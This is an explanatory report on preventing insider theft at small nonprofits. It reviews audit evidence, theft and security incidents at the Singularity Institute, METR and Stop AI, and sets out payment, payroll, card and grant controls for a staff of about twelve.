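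The IRS asks whether an outside party performs management duties such as hiring, budgeting and supervising programs, and it does not count payroll processing or similar services that involve no significant decisions. The finding about in-house management is therefore not a reason to avoid hiring an outside bookkeeper, which is often the easiest way for a small office to involve a second person in its accounts.

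The paper also reports that charities with government grants were 38% less likely to have a diversion, but this result is much weaker than it looks. Charities with diversions were more likely to have such grants, at 46% against 33%. The relation reverses only when the regression adjusts for the number of revenue sources, which includes government grants. Adding a grant therefore changes two terms, −0.377 for the grant and +0.791 for the extra source, which together predict a higher chance of a diversion.

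The link with audits is more believable, but audits may not be the cause. A director who is stealing has good reason to avoid hiring an auditor, so the theft could explain the missing audit. Careful boards may also both commission audits and hire honest managers. Harris and colleagues point out that well-governed charities are more likely to detect and report a theft, which makes good governance look less protective than it is. The audit link was also statistically unclear in the 2008 and 2009 filings alone, though it held for later years.

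*Nonprofit organization fraud reporting*, which examined 428 nonprofits between 2009 and 2015, also found that federal audits and the use of independent accountants were among the main factors in the odds of a reported diversion. Board independence was another, but Harris and colleagues found no clear link between board independence and diversion after adjustment. The evidence for outside accountants is therefore more consistent than the evidence for any particular kind of board.

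### Experiments and natural experiments

In an experiment, researchers assign a control at random, while in a natural experiment, who gets it depends on something unrelated to honesty, such as a legal threshold. None of the studies below measured theft in nonprofits, but they are better evidence of a control's effects than the surveys are.

The closest test of transaction monitoring comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that looks for signs of employee theft in sales records. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the study could compare changes at restaurants that had the software with changes at those that did not yet have it. Theft fell, mainly because workers changed their behavior rather than because companies replaced them. Revenue rose by about 7%, according to Washington University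 in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

This is good evidence that people steal less when someone examines their transactions. Its main limit is that waiters don't run the software that monitors them, whereas in a small nonprofit the person most able to steal may also prepare the reports that everyone else reads.

The strongest evidence on audits is a randomized trial by Olken in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, described in *Government Audits* (Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli, 2023). Making a government audit certain significantly reduced the amount of missing money, but around 20% of the funds remained unaccounted for, perhaps because punishment was still far less certain than the audit. *Government Audits* also describes a study from Chile, where audits of government purchasing led officials to shift from open auctions to less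 transparent methods that auditors were less likely to check. If people can predict what will be checked, they may move what they want to hide elsewhere.

Audits in the United States have shown less dramatic results. Cuneo and colleagues compared local governments in New York State just above and just below the amount of federal money that triggers a compulsory audit. Those just above it were 21 to 28 percentage points more likely to have an audit, but the audits had no measurable effect on their revenues or spending. Most of the audit reports they read contained no findings, and the rest mostly reported minor problems such as paperwork errors. However, the study measured budgets, not theft, and a clerk's theft of $40,000 would hardly show in a town's budget. It also tested the effect of one more audit in a country where audits are already common, so it doesn't show that towns would stay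 honest without audits.

*The Effect of Financial Audits on Governance Practices* (Duguay, 2024) used a similar method for nonprofits, comparing organizations on either side of the revenue thresholds that exempt smaller ones from audits. Audits caused nonprofits to adopt conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies and to have a committee formally approve the chief executive's pay. Nepotism fell, as did the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of other employees. Hiring relatives and overpaying oneself, like theft, are ways for managers to benefit at an organization's expense, though these results don't measure theft. The effects were larger where an audit committee oversaw the audit or the board was already independent.

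An audit's value also depends on the auditor. Nonprofits that spend enough federal grant money must have an audit, but they choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Contagious Deregulation* (Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu, 2024) studied what happened when the government raised the spending threshold from $500,000 to $750,000 and some auditors lost their smaller clients. Those auditors then issued up to 41% fewer negative opinions to their remaining clients. The paper attributes this to competition, since clients that receive a negative opinion are more likely to change auditors. The board, not the manager whose accounts will be audited, should therefore choose the auditor.

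### What a staff of ten could run

Regular review of transactions is best supported by the evidence. Management review and data monitoring show the largest differences in ACFE's data, and the restaurant study suggests that such checks change behavior. They are also easier in a small organization than in a large one. An office of ten might make fifty payments a month, which a board treasurer can read through in an hour without software. The reviewer has to be someone who cannot make payments, and the list has to come directly from the bank.

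Unannounced checks are almost as well supported and cost little more. A board member could pick five payments each quarter, ask for the invoices, and confirm two of them with the suppliers. Varying which payments are picked matters, given what happened in Chile. Following up on anything that looks wrong also matters, because the Indonesian results suggest that checks have limited effect when punishment is unlikely.

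Reasonable evidence supports external audits as a way to improve governance and perhaps to discourage theft, but they are a poor way to catch it. Audits first exposed no more than 3% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 study, and the frauds they exposed had typically run for 18 months. A ten-person organization that can't afford a full audit could pay an independent accountant for a more limited review, or look for one who will work for free. Adopting a conflict-of-interest policy and asking the board to read Form 990 before it is filed take only a few hours, so both are worth doing even though the evidence for them is weaker.

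Job rotation is unrealistic when only one person knows how to run payroll. A mandatory two-week vacation is feasible if a colleague or the outside bookkeeper makes the payments during that time and the organization suspends the absent person's access. The only evidence for this control is ACFE's comparison of victim organizations, but the organization also gains someone who can pay the bills when the usual person is ill.

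## What losses have AI safety organizations reported?

AI safety organizations have publicly reported very few losses. The only well-documented theft of money from an AI safety research organization appears to be from 2009, when a contractor took $118,803 from the Singularity Institute. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, an outsider used a stolen key to use AI credits worth about $600,000. In the other, outsiders probed METR's systems while some sensitive data was accidentally exposed to the internet. At Stop AI, an activist group, a dispute over access to funds allegedly turned violent in 2025. These cases are too few to calculate a theft rate, but they include details that survey tables leave out, such as who had access and why nobody noticed.

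### The Singularity Institute theft

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the first organizations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) compared the $118,803 loss with the institute's 2009 budget of $541,080, of which it was 22%. The loss was less than twice the median nonprofit theft in ACFE's 2026 cases, and was dangerous mainly because the institute was so small.

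The institute's tax return for 2009 described the loss as "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" and added little except that the institute had gone to court to recover the money. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of the institute's tax returns, noted that the theft had lowered year-end assets and that reserves would not cover a year of operation.

According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the institute ended 2010 with net assets of $439,831 after a surplus of $270,229, so it must have started that year with about $170,000. At the 2009 rate of spending, those reserves would have lasted less than four months, or more than six if the money had not been stolen.

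The contractor's job required access to the institute's money. While the case was pending, a commenter who seemed to know the institute's finances wrote that only this contractor had such access and that the controls on it had obviously been insufficient. ProPublica's data for 2010 list $201,200 in executive pay and no other salaries, which suggests the institute had few employees who could have checked a contractor's work.

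An early report of an arrest in the case put the loss at $51,000, less than half the final figure. The institute presumably found more missing money as it reviewed its records. An organization that discovers a theft should therefore treat the first total as a minimum and keep looking.

Few people seem to have been checking the institute's figures. *SIAI*, written by a donor, reports that the opening balance on the 2006 return was $70,179 lower than the previous year's figures implied. It concludes that no money was missing, because later returns showed the expected balances, and suggests that one return had left out some program expenses. The discrepancy has no known connection to the theft, but it was large enough that anyone who compared the two public filings should have spotted it easily.

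The same commenter said that after the theft, only the president and the chief operating officer could use the accounts, while others, including board members, could view them. Letting more people view the accounts was probably the more valuable change, because it allows someone who cannot move money to see where it goes, and that kind of check has the best evidence behind it. Limiting access to two senior people removes the risk from contractors, but either of the two could still steal unless each payment needed approval from both. The commenter did not say whether payments needed both.

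In 2011, the criminal case was still open and the institute had recovered little of the money. Public sources give no clear account of a verdict or later repayment.

### The argument over disclosure

Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His essay explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and most of it concerned the institute's arguments about AI. The theft was one of several reasons he gave for doubting the institute's competence. He thought a theft so large relative to the budget should not happen in such a small organization, and called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls." He also objected that the institute had never publicly given a satisfactory account of what had happened or where the case stood. He accepted that it might have to omit some details, but asked for an official statement with as much information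 as it could reasonably give.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director after the theft, read a draft and largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence. In the discussion that followed, he argued that thefts of this size are less rare than they seem because many nonprofits do not report them. He knew of one charity that told nobody about a larger theft because it expected donors to punish it for the theft and give it no credit for honesty. He feared that donors would treat the institute the same way.

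One reader said that a friend studying accounting and finance would never donate to an organization without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant prepared the institute's tax returns, but that its books were not yet in good enough order for an audit. He was interviewing bookkeepers to fix this, and he offered to reserve donations for the bookkeeping and the audit if donors asked. He believed most charities of that size went without an audit because of the cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher and a member of its board, wrote that the federal tax authorities expected outside accounting only above $2 million a year in donations. Muehlhauser corrected him, saying that the threshold came from California, which required an audit at that level.

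Whatever the legal threshold, an audit would have been an expensive way to address this risk, since audits expose only a small share of frauds. Having a board member read the bank statement each month would have cost nothing and might have revealed the payments much sooner. The bookkeeper was a better idea than the audit, as long as the bookkeeper could not also make payments.

Yudkowsky said the board had discussed the likely damage to its reputation before it decided to report the theft. It went ahead partly because it did not want to keep a secret that someone could later expose, and partly because it felt it owed donors honesty. As a third reason, Yudkowsky said he had read that people who steal from nonprofits typically move through several of them before one is willing to accept the embarrassment of reporting and prosecuting. He cited no data for this pattern, but the argument does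 not depend on its being typical, because a charity that quietly dismisses a thief leaves no record for the next employer to find.

The institute had to disclose the theft of $118,803 because it filed the full Form 990 for 2009, which required it to report any diversion above 5% of its year-end assets, or about $9,000. It also told supporters about the theft, which the form did not require. In December 2009 its president, Michael Vassar, emailed them that a trusted person had taken advantage of that trust and that the pending legal action limited what he could say.

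The institute's income shows little sign that donors punished it, as had been feared. Contributions were $756,002 in 2010, the year after the email, according to ProPublica. That was more than the institute's whole budget for 2009. Contributions fell to $664,211 in 2011 but rose to $1,006,055 in 2012, the year of Karnofsky's essay. They might have been higher without the theft, and some donors surely did stay away. But *SIAI*, written with knowledge of the theft, judged the institute's finances sound and reported its author's decision to donate. Another commenter suspected that some of the harm to the institute's reputation came from disclosing only part of the story, which left outsiders to guess the rest. Half of Karnofsky's complaint was likewise about the missing explanation.

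### METR's stolen key

METR's 2026 incidents count as insider risk because staff decisions made them possible, although they involved outsiders rather than a dishonest colleague. In March, according to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's general account for publicly available AI models. A program can use such a key to send requests to a developer's models and charge them to the account. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet but meant to protect it with a Google login.

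The researcher had built the application with AI-generated code, and a flaw in that code silently disabled the login check. Engineers call this failing open, meaning that everyone gets in when the check breaks. A system that failed closed would have locked everyone out, including the researcher, who would have noticed immediately. The server was open to anyone for several days. An outsider found the server, took the key, and used it for three weeks.

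The credits consumed would have cost about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. That is five times what the Singularity Institute lost, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the sum is the credits' commercial value and not a direct financial loss. The developer bore the cost of running the models, which was probably lower than the retail price.

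METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the spending:

- METR's own experiments use models very heavily. Tests of unreleased models also produce many spurious errors about usage limits, so staff had grown used to warnings that meant nothing.
- METR's internal dashboard did not show all users when the account was hitting its limits.
- METR was not paying, so no budget would run out, and it had no way to set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

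The third reason matters most for other small organizations, because many of them also rely on donated computing. A bill is an independent record of what an organization has used, and somebody has to approve it. An unexplained charge of $200,000 in the first week would have been difficult to overlook, even at an organization that runs large experiments. Organizations that use free credits receive no bill, so they lose this automatic check. They can restore it by asking the developer for a regular usage statement and comparing it with the experiments their staff ran.

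METR does keep its more sensitive material behind separate barriers, which probably prevented a much worse incident. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or to keys for nonpublic models, so the stolen key gave access only to what any paying customer could use. The same mistake by someone with broader access could have exposed a developer's unreleased model.

Once METR realized that the extra usage did not come from its own tests, it traced the key to the personal server. It then withdrew all of the researcher's access, copied the server for investigation and shut it down, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Withdrawing access was a sensible precaution, even though it can look like an accusation, because nobody yet knew what else the outsider had reached. METR also told the AI company that supplied the credits. METR's security consultant,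 Calif, carried out its own assessment, and METR found no sign that the damage went beyond the one key.

### Sensitive data within reach

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models. They used AI agents to automate much of their search for weaknesses in METR's public systems, and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins.

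Around the same time, two separate mistakes by METR had made sensitive data accessible through its public website, where anyone can read records of how AI models behaved in its tests. METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying the database behind the site. The tool was supposed to return only public records, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished ones. Someone had also accidentally included some sensitive model data in the database, which was meant to hold only results from nonsensitive models.

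An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR, which took the tool offline and paid a reward. The hackers had interacted with the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or reached any nonpublic data. To get the sensitive records, they would have had to find and exploit the bug, identify the right files, and download them without causing any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely.

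After the warning, METR first switched off nearly all its public services, including the faulty tool, and suspended staff access to sensitive data until it understood the attack. A few days later it put the tool back online, still unaware of the bug. Taking a system down reduces the danger only temporarily unless someone inspects the system before it goes back online.

The table sets out the gaps in both incidents.

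| What was missing | What followed | What METR changed |
|---|---|---|
| A clear enough rule about METR's keys on personal systems | A working key sat on a researcher's own server | Clearer and broader rules for all employees and contractors |
| A formal security review before researchers put applications online | Nobody caught the flaw that switched off the login | A formal review process |
| A spending limit or alert on the key | The thief used it for three weeks | Spending alerts where possible, and monitoring for unusual use |
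| Full separation of public websites from internal data | A bug in a public tool put unpublished results within reach | A separate environment for public applications |

Background checks on staff would not have closed any of these gaps, because none of them required a dishonest employee. METR's 2025 security audit covered its testing platform, but the March incident began on a server that METR didn't own. Researchers who can set up their own servers in an afternoon can easily move work outside the controls an auditor has approved.

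METR also hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time security engineer, shut down systems it no longer needed, and made its credentials expire sooner. An organization of ten could not afford those hires, but it could adopt the written rule and, where the provider offers one, the spending alert. Together, these two measures would probably have prevented the March incident or ended it within days.

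This is METR's own account, and several of the AI companies it works with saw the text before publication and suggested minor wording changes. The most important claim, that no sensitive data was taken, depends on METR's records of who did what. Those records were less complete than METR would now like, since it extended its logging of database queries and key usage after the incidents. METR did publish several facts that make it look careless, including its mistake in restoring the faulty tool, which is a reason to trust the rest of the account.

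### A demand for funds at Stop AI

Stop AI campaigns for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and does no research. Its protesters have blocked the doors of AI companies. In November 2025, after an argument about the wording of a message for a demonstration, one of its co-founders allegedly demanded access to the group's funds. The group's recently elected leader refused because he was worried about what the co-founder might do with the money. According to the leader, the co-founder then punched him several times in the head.

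Stop AI's public statement, included in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, also says that the co-founder assaulted a member who had refused him access to funds. The group expelled him. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that he disappeared within days and was still missing in April 2026. The public account therefore comes from his former colleagues.

No money is known to have left the group, so in the narrow sense the control worked. The co-founder could not reach the funds alone, and the person who could refuse did. But he allegedly ended up in the emergency room as a result. In their advice, fraud examiners generally assume that a thief wants to stay hidden, and separating duties offers less protection against someone willing to use force openly. If a payment also needs approval from someone in another location, the person being threatened can truthfully say that giving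 in would not release the money. That may not calm an angry colleague, but it removes the reason to threaten one person in particular.

The dispute also began over strategy, and the group has not accused the co-founder of wanting the money for himself. People who believe that AI may soon kill everyone could feel entitled to use an organization's money or secrets in ways their colleagues have rejected. Research organizations employ people with similar beliefs, though nothing suggests that violence is common among them.

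### Why few public cases are weak evidence of safety

One disclosed theft since 2009 is about what an ordinary group of charities would produce. Roughly one US charity in 1,400 disclosed a significant diversion for 2010. At that rate, 100 organizations would average one disclosure every fourteen years. The public record would probably look much the same if AI safety organizations were twice or half as honest as other charities.

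The reporting threshold also rises as an organization grows, so larger thefts can go unreported. By 2021, when MIRI had revenue of $25.6 million and assets of $29.7 million according to ProPublica, its threshold had risen from about $9,000 to the maximum of $250,000. Organizations outside the United States generally do not file this form, and neither do projects that operate as part of a larger charity. The form is also of little use for finding leaks, because it has a question about diverted assets but none about copied research or exposed credentials.

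Many of the disclosed diversions on The Washington Post's list had received no press coverage, according to KQED's *Local nonprofits on list of organizations hit by theft, fraud*. The list included the Tides Foundation, which makes grants to groups working for social change. A long-time employee there took about $45,000 a year for three years, using false emails, invoices and progress reports from nonexistent projects. A funder of AI safety research could suffer the same fraud. Its grants often pay for months of thinking and writing, and a false progress report on such work may look much like a true one from a slow project.

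METR learned of the May attack from a tip-off and of the bug from an outside researcher, and might otherwise have missed both. It told the AI company about the March theft while responding to it but did not publish an account until August 31, so the theft was missing from METR's public record for about five months. In February, METR wrote in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that it keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. An organization that keeps such a log will know of more incidents than one that doesn't, even if the first is safer.

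Small research organizations also have a particular reason not to disclose leaks. Their access to unreleased models depends on the trust of a few AI developers, and they could lose it by admitting a leak publicly but might keep it if they apologize privately. A lack of publicly reported leaks could therefore mean that security is very good, that copying went undetected, or that organizations and developers settled incidents privately. To find out which, funders could ask for incident logs in confidence and treat an empty log at an organization of thirty people as a reason to ask more questions.

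## How can a small staff divide control over money?

A staff of twelve can arrange its payments so that nobody can send money alone and somebody who can't send money sees every payment. One person prepares each payment, a second releases it through the bank, an outside bookkeeper records it, and a board treasurer checks the bookkeeper's records against the bank's. Together they spend roughly seven or eight hours a month on this. It stops most simple thefts, but plausible false invoices and small purchases that nobody adds up can still get through.

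### Following an $18,000 invoice

A hypothetical research nonprofit has twelve staff, including a director and an operations lead. Its bookkeeper is an outside contractor, and its treasurer is an unpaid board member. A researcher wants to pay a firm to label 6,000 transcripts of AI models' behavior at $3 each.

1. The researcher requests the work in writing, and the director approves the order after checking the budget.
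2. The operations lead asks the firm for its bank details. Because the firm is new, the bookkeeper phones it on the number from its website to confirm them.
3. The labels arrive, and the researcher confirms in writing that all 6,000 are there and usable.
4. The firm sends its invoice. The operations lead compares it with the order and the researcher's confirmation, then creates a payment in the online bank.
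5. The bank holds the payment until the director logs in, compares the payee, account number and amount with the invoice, and releases the money.
6. The bookkeeper records the date, payee and purpose in the accounts.
7. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper reconciles the accounts with the bank statement. The treasurer reviews the result while looking at the bank account directly, and asks to see a few of the invoices.

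The director authorizes spending, and the director and operations lead share custody of the money, so neither can move it alone. The bookkeeper records transactions and reconciles the accounts, and the treasurer reviews each reconciliation. This division follows the Charity Commission's guidance for England and Wales, *Internal financial controls for charities*, which calls for at least two people to be involved in every transaction and a second person to review each reconciliation.

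The nonprofit's bookkeeper has two of the four duties but cannot move money. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, describes a similar arrangement in its model office. One employee both adjusts the accounting records and reconciles the bank account. She can do both fairly safely because she never handles customers' payments and cannot transfer funds.

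Each person could still steal something without help from a colleague.

| Person | Access to the bank account | Theft still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | None | Order work from a firm the researcher secretly owns, and confirm that it arrived |
| Operations lead | Creates payments | Invent a supplier of something only operations uses, such as recruitment advice, and hope the director releases the payment |
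| Director | Releases payments | Order unnecessary services from a company the director secretly owns |
| Bookkeeper | View only | Bill the nonprofit for hours never worked |
| Treasurer | View only | Nothing directly, though a careless treasurer leaves everyone else unchecked |

Each of these thefts works only if a colleague believes a false story, which makes it harder than taking money from an account that nobody else watches. The best defense is to ask what the nonprofit received for its money. If only the operations lead has met the recruitment adviser, the treasurer should ask to speak to someone the adviser helped hire.

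The handovers between steps also need attention. *Strong controls, weak links*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, draws on a student's interviews with charity auditors and finance leaders. It reports that gaps tend to appear where controls meet rather than where controls are missing. In the example, the most dangerous handover is between the fourth and fifth steps, because the director might approve a genuine invoice while the bank pays whatever account number the operations lead typed in. The director therefore compares account numbers as well as amounts.

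### Approvals that the bank enforces

A rule that two people must approve each payment works best when it is set up in the online banking system, because the bank then won't send the money until the second person agrees. The Charity Commission recommends this and says users should not share their security details with one another. *Lessons for charities*, from the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, also calls two-person authorization best practice.

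Requiring two signatures on a check offers much less protection. The Office of the Washington State Auditor warns that some banks do not verify that both signatures are present, and a thief can forge them. The NonProfit Times' *Accountant Stole $2.6 Million From NPO* describes an accounting manager who created false bills in the names of real suppliers, changed the payee to herself in the accounting software, and forged the signatures of the president and vice president.

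Bank-enforced approval also protects against outsiders who steal one person's login. Hackers used a stolen login to wire $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri title company, to Cyprus in a single transfer (Krebs on Security, 2013). The company had declined its bank's recommendation that two employees approve every transfer. It had also declined a daily transfer limit, which the bank would have enforced automatically (*Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, 8th Cir. 2014). The company sued the bank, but the court decided that the company had to bear the loss (Justia case summary, 2014). A nonprofit that turns down a second approval for convenience could also have to bear the loss from such a theft.

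Whoever administers the online banking may be able to add users or switch off the second approval. The Charity Commission therefore asks charities to require two people for any change to the bank mandate, which sets out who may manage the accounts, and says the second should be a trustee. In the example, that trustee would be the board chair, not the treasurer, because the Commission also wants the people who authorize changes to the account to take no part in reconciliation.

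The main weakness of a second approval is that it can become automatic. A director who releases fifty payments without opening an invoice adds almost no protection. The treasurer can test for this during quarterly spot checks by asking the director what each sampled payment was for.

### Records that come straight from the bank

The treasurer needs a login that allows them to view every transaction but not create or approve any. Without it, the treasurer depends on copies from the staff, which may come from the person who is stealing.

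*Colorado Woman Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, describes an employee of the American Horse Council, a trade association in Washington, DC. She kept the accounting records, reconciled the bank account, gave board members their copies of the bank statements, and was the outside auditors' only contact. Between 2012 and 2018 she took about $646,000, and she returned $100,500 of it before anyone discovered the theft. She may have altered the copies, or the board may not have read them closely. In either case, a treasurer who could view the account directly could have seen the payments within weeks.

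About $415,000 of that money went to her personal credit card, mostly through online debits. The payee usually starts a debit, so a card company that has the nonprofit's account number can collect a payment without anyone at the nonprofit creating a transfer, and the second approver may never see it. Many US banks will block debits from companies the customer has not approved in advance. The Charity Commission also recommends checking all automatic payments each month.

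The employee also diverted about $61,000 from the association's PayPal account. Online payment accounts are easy to forget because they are separate from the bank and its approvals. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas reports in *Church Finance Manager Sentenced to 4+ Years for Embezzling $261,000* that a finance manager who embezzled $261,440 from a church in Lubbock, Texas, was the only employee with access to its PayPal account. The twelve-person nonprofit should list every account that can hold money, including donation platforms, and let the treasurer view each one.

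The board should also receive audit reports directly from the auditors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one nonprofit's chief executive forged audit reports on the accounting firm's letterhead and gave them to her board.

### New suppliers and changed bank details

Inventing a supplier and switching a real supplier's bank details both require edit access to the list of payees. Switched details are harder to spot because the name, invoice and amount are all genuine. Outsiders can also cause a switch by emailing staff and posing as a supplier that has changed banks.

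In the example, the operations lead enters the details and the bookkeeper phones the supplier to confirm them. The phone number has to come from the contract or the supplier's website, because a thief who sends false bank details can also send a false phone number. Some banks can also restrict payments to accounts the organization has already authorized, which the Charity Commission suggests as extra protection. The second person then checks most carefully when an account is added.

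Organizations that pay many suppliers at once often create a payment file in their accounting software and upload it to the bank. The Charity Commission says nobody should be able to edit the file between those steps. Otherwise, someone could change one of thirty account numbers, and the total would still match the amount the director approved.

A phone call confirms that an account belongs to a supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier does any work, because a shell company's owner will also confirm the details. The Office of the Washington State Auditor therefore advises managers to check that a new supplier is a legitimate business and to compare suppliers' addresses and phone numbers with those of employees. With a dozen employees and a few new suppliers a month, the bookkeeper can do this comparison in minutes.

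### Why approval thresholds fail

Many organizations require a second approval only for payments above a certain amount. This saves time, but it doesn't limit the number of smaller payments one person can make. If the threshold is $5,000, an operations lead could pay a shell company $4,900 every week, or $254,800 a year, without a second approval.

According to CFO Dive, the finance chief of a Dallas mental health charity took $2.1 million between 2016 and 2023, keeping each check below $10,000 so that it did not need the president's or treasurer's signature. At that size he needed more than 200 checks, or about three a month.

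A cumulative limit caps the total one person can pay out in a given period. The most that person can take is the cap multiplied by the number of periods before somebody notices. The table compares several rules.

| What one person may pay without a second approval | Most that person could take |
|---|---|
| Any payment under $5,000, used once a week at $4,900 | $254,800 in a year |
| Up to $10,000 a day, on 250 banking days | $2.5 million in a year |
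| Up to $5,000 a month in total | $60,000 in a year |
| Up to $5,000 a month, with the treasurer checking each month's payments early in the next | About $10,000 before the first check |

The second row shows why a daily limit does little against an employee who can spread a theft over many days, though it is useful against a hacker who has to act quickly. The last row assumes that the thief uses two months' allowances before the treasurer reviews the payments, and that the treasurer then recognizes them as false.

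A limit on the total paid to each supplier also helps. Without one, someone could avoid the threshold by splitting the $18,000 invoice into four payments of $4,500. But a supplier limit won't stop a thief who invents several suppliers, so the limit on each person's total matters more.

Some banks can't enforce a monthly limit on total payments. The nonprofit can get the same result by opening a second account for small payments and having two people approve a transfer of $5,000 into it each month. If the account has no overdraft, nobody can take more than it holds. For the same reason, the Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests separate accounts for payroll and supplier payments.

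The simplest solution for a staff of twelve is to have the director approve every bank transfer, whatever the amount. At fifty payments a month and two minutes each, this takes less than two hours a month. Approval thresholds are more useful for cards, where waiting for a colleague's approval before every purchase would be impractical.

### Cards and false receipts

A company card lets one person spend money immediately, so the organization sets a spending limit beforehand and checks receipts afterward. The limit works automatically, but the receipts help only if someone compares them with the card statement.

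*Ex-Employee Sentenced in Theft of $333,000 From Her Former Non-Profit Employer*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, shows how that comparison can fail. Two employees of a Washington nonprofit spent $393,340 on its corporate card. Starting in January 2020, they bought gift cards, electronics and beauty products on Amazon, and the nonprofit paid the card bill every month. If the purchases continued until the nonprofit dismissed one of the employees in May 2022, they averaged about $14,000 a month.

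The nonprofit's control required employees to log every card purchase and upload the invoice. The two left some purchases out of the log, and one of them created fake invoices for other purchases. He was also among the few people working in the office during the pandemic, so he could receive his colleague's packages. The scheme ended when a new chief financial officer questioned how much one department was buying from Amazon.

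Matching every line of the card statement to an entry in the log would have exposed the purchases missing from it. The Charity Commission asks charities to do this and to send each statement to someone other than the cardholder. This check would not have exposed the purchases with fake invoices. In ACFE's 2026 study, fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%, so a receipt is fairly weak evidence if it comes from the person who spent the money. The seller's order history is better evidence. The nonprofit could require staff to buy only through its business account with the seller, where the bookkeeper can see each order and delivery address.

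A spending limit would have reduced the loss even if every document had looked perfect. A limit of $3,000 a month would have capped charges on the card at $84,000 over those 28 months. Blocking purchases by type of shop would have done much less, because Amazon also sells office supplies.

The twelve-person nonprofit might issue three cards with monthly limits of $2,000, raise a limit temporarily for a large trip, and ban gift cards unless the director approves them in advance. The Charity Commission advises against preloaded cash cards because they leave no transaction history, and gift cards have the same drawback. Staff who change jobs should return their cards. One of the Washington employees had bought supplies as an administrative assistant but had since become an accountant, a job that presumably did not involve making purchases.

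### Payroll, reimbursements and the director's expenses

Payroll can bypass a second approval even when the bank requires one. A payroll company often collects everyone's pay as a single sum, so the director sees a total of perhaps $95,000 and cannot easily notice an extra $2,000 in it.

A finance and human resources manager at Promise Community Homes, a charity in St. Louis, was responsible for payroll, expense reimbursements and the books. She added 71 unauthorized payroll deposits for herself and took $690,902 over more than a decade, according to *Former Charity Employee Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Missouri.

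| How she took it | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll deposits | 71 | $139,810 | $1,969 |
| Expense reimbursements | 181 | $407,186 | $2,250 |
| Card purchases | 184 | $133,210 | $724 |

The rest was payroll tax that the charity overpaid as a result. With averages this low, a $5,000 approval threshold would probably have missed most of the payments.

In the twelve-person nonprofit, the treasurer can get the list of payments directly from the payroll company each month and compare it with the salaries that the director and board have approved. This takes about fifteen minutes for twelve names. The treasurer looks for payments to someone who has left, an unexplained raise, a second payment to the same person, or two people with the same bank account. The Office of the Washington State Auditor also warns that a payroll clerk can keep a departed employee on the payroll and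 change the bank details. If the payroll software can restrict this access, the person who runs payroll should not be able to change bank details.

Reimbursements cost Promise Community Homes nearly three times as much as the false payroll deposits. The Charity Commission's rule is that nobody may approve their own claim, and its *Checklist for reviewing your charity's internal financial controls* (2023) also calls for two approvers other than the claimant. But the manager also doctored receipts, so an approver who looked at one claim at a time might have seen nothing wrong. Her claims averaged roughly $36,000 a year over her employment, which is unusually high for an office job. A quarterly list of total reimbursements per person would have made this obvious, and accounting software can usually produce one in a minute.

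Someone who does not report to the director should approve the director's expense claims. The National Rifle Association paid for its leader to take chartered flights to the Bahamas with family and friends, at $44,700 to $107,620 a trip. *Nonprofit Governance and Financial Stewardship Workshop* (Sugarman, 2026) reports that a court found the board and its committees had failed to supervise spending properly. A director of twelve people is unlikely to charter a jet, but an operations lead who reports to the director would still find it hard to reject the director's hotel bill. The treasurer should approve the director's claims and card statement every month. This check does not cover purchases the director asks someone else to make.

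### Grants and cryptocurrency

If the nonprofit also gives small grants to independent researchers, checks designed for suppliers will work less well for those grants, because almost every recipient is a new payee and there may be no delivered goods to count. An employee could invent an applicant, or approve a friend who doesn't intend to do the research. The Charity Commission warns that bank transfers are difficult to recall after a fraud or mistake, and it may be even harder to pursue a recipient in another country.

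The first safeguard is to have different people choose recipients and pay them. In the example, two researchers recommend a grant, the director approves it, and the operations lead prepares the payment. Someone other than the person who found the applicant should hold a short video call to confirm the applicant's identity and bank details. The Charity Commission's *Due diligence, monitoring and end use of funds* asks trustees to be confident that they know the people the charity works with, and the call is a modest version of that check.

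The nonprofit can also pay in installments. If it splits a $12,000 grant into three payments of $4,000, a false applicant gets only the first before someone expects to see work. A written report is not enough to release the next payment, since false progress reports were part of the fraud at the Tides Foundation. A twenty-minute conversation with a researcher who knows the subject is much harder to fake. Installments burden honest recipients, who may need the money for rent, so the nonprofit may prefer to accept the risk for very small grants.

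Cryptocurrency payments are the hardest to reverse. Whoever has the private key, a secret number that authorizes transfers, can send the entire balance anywhere within minutes, and no bank can recall it. The Charity Commission says charities should be certain they have the expertise to manage the risks before they accept cryptocurrency. Only 4% of ACFE's 2026 cases involved it, most commonly to launder stolen money. But most of the victims probably held no cryptocurrency, so the low figure is little reassurance to an organization that does.

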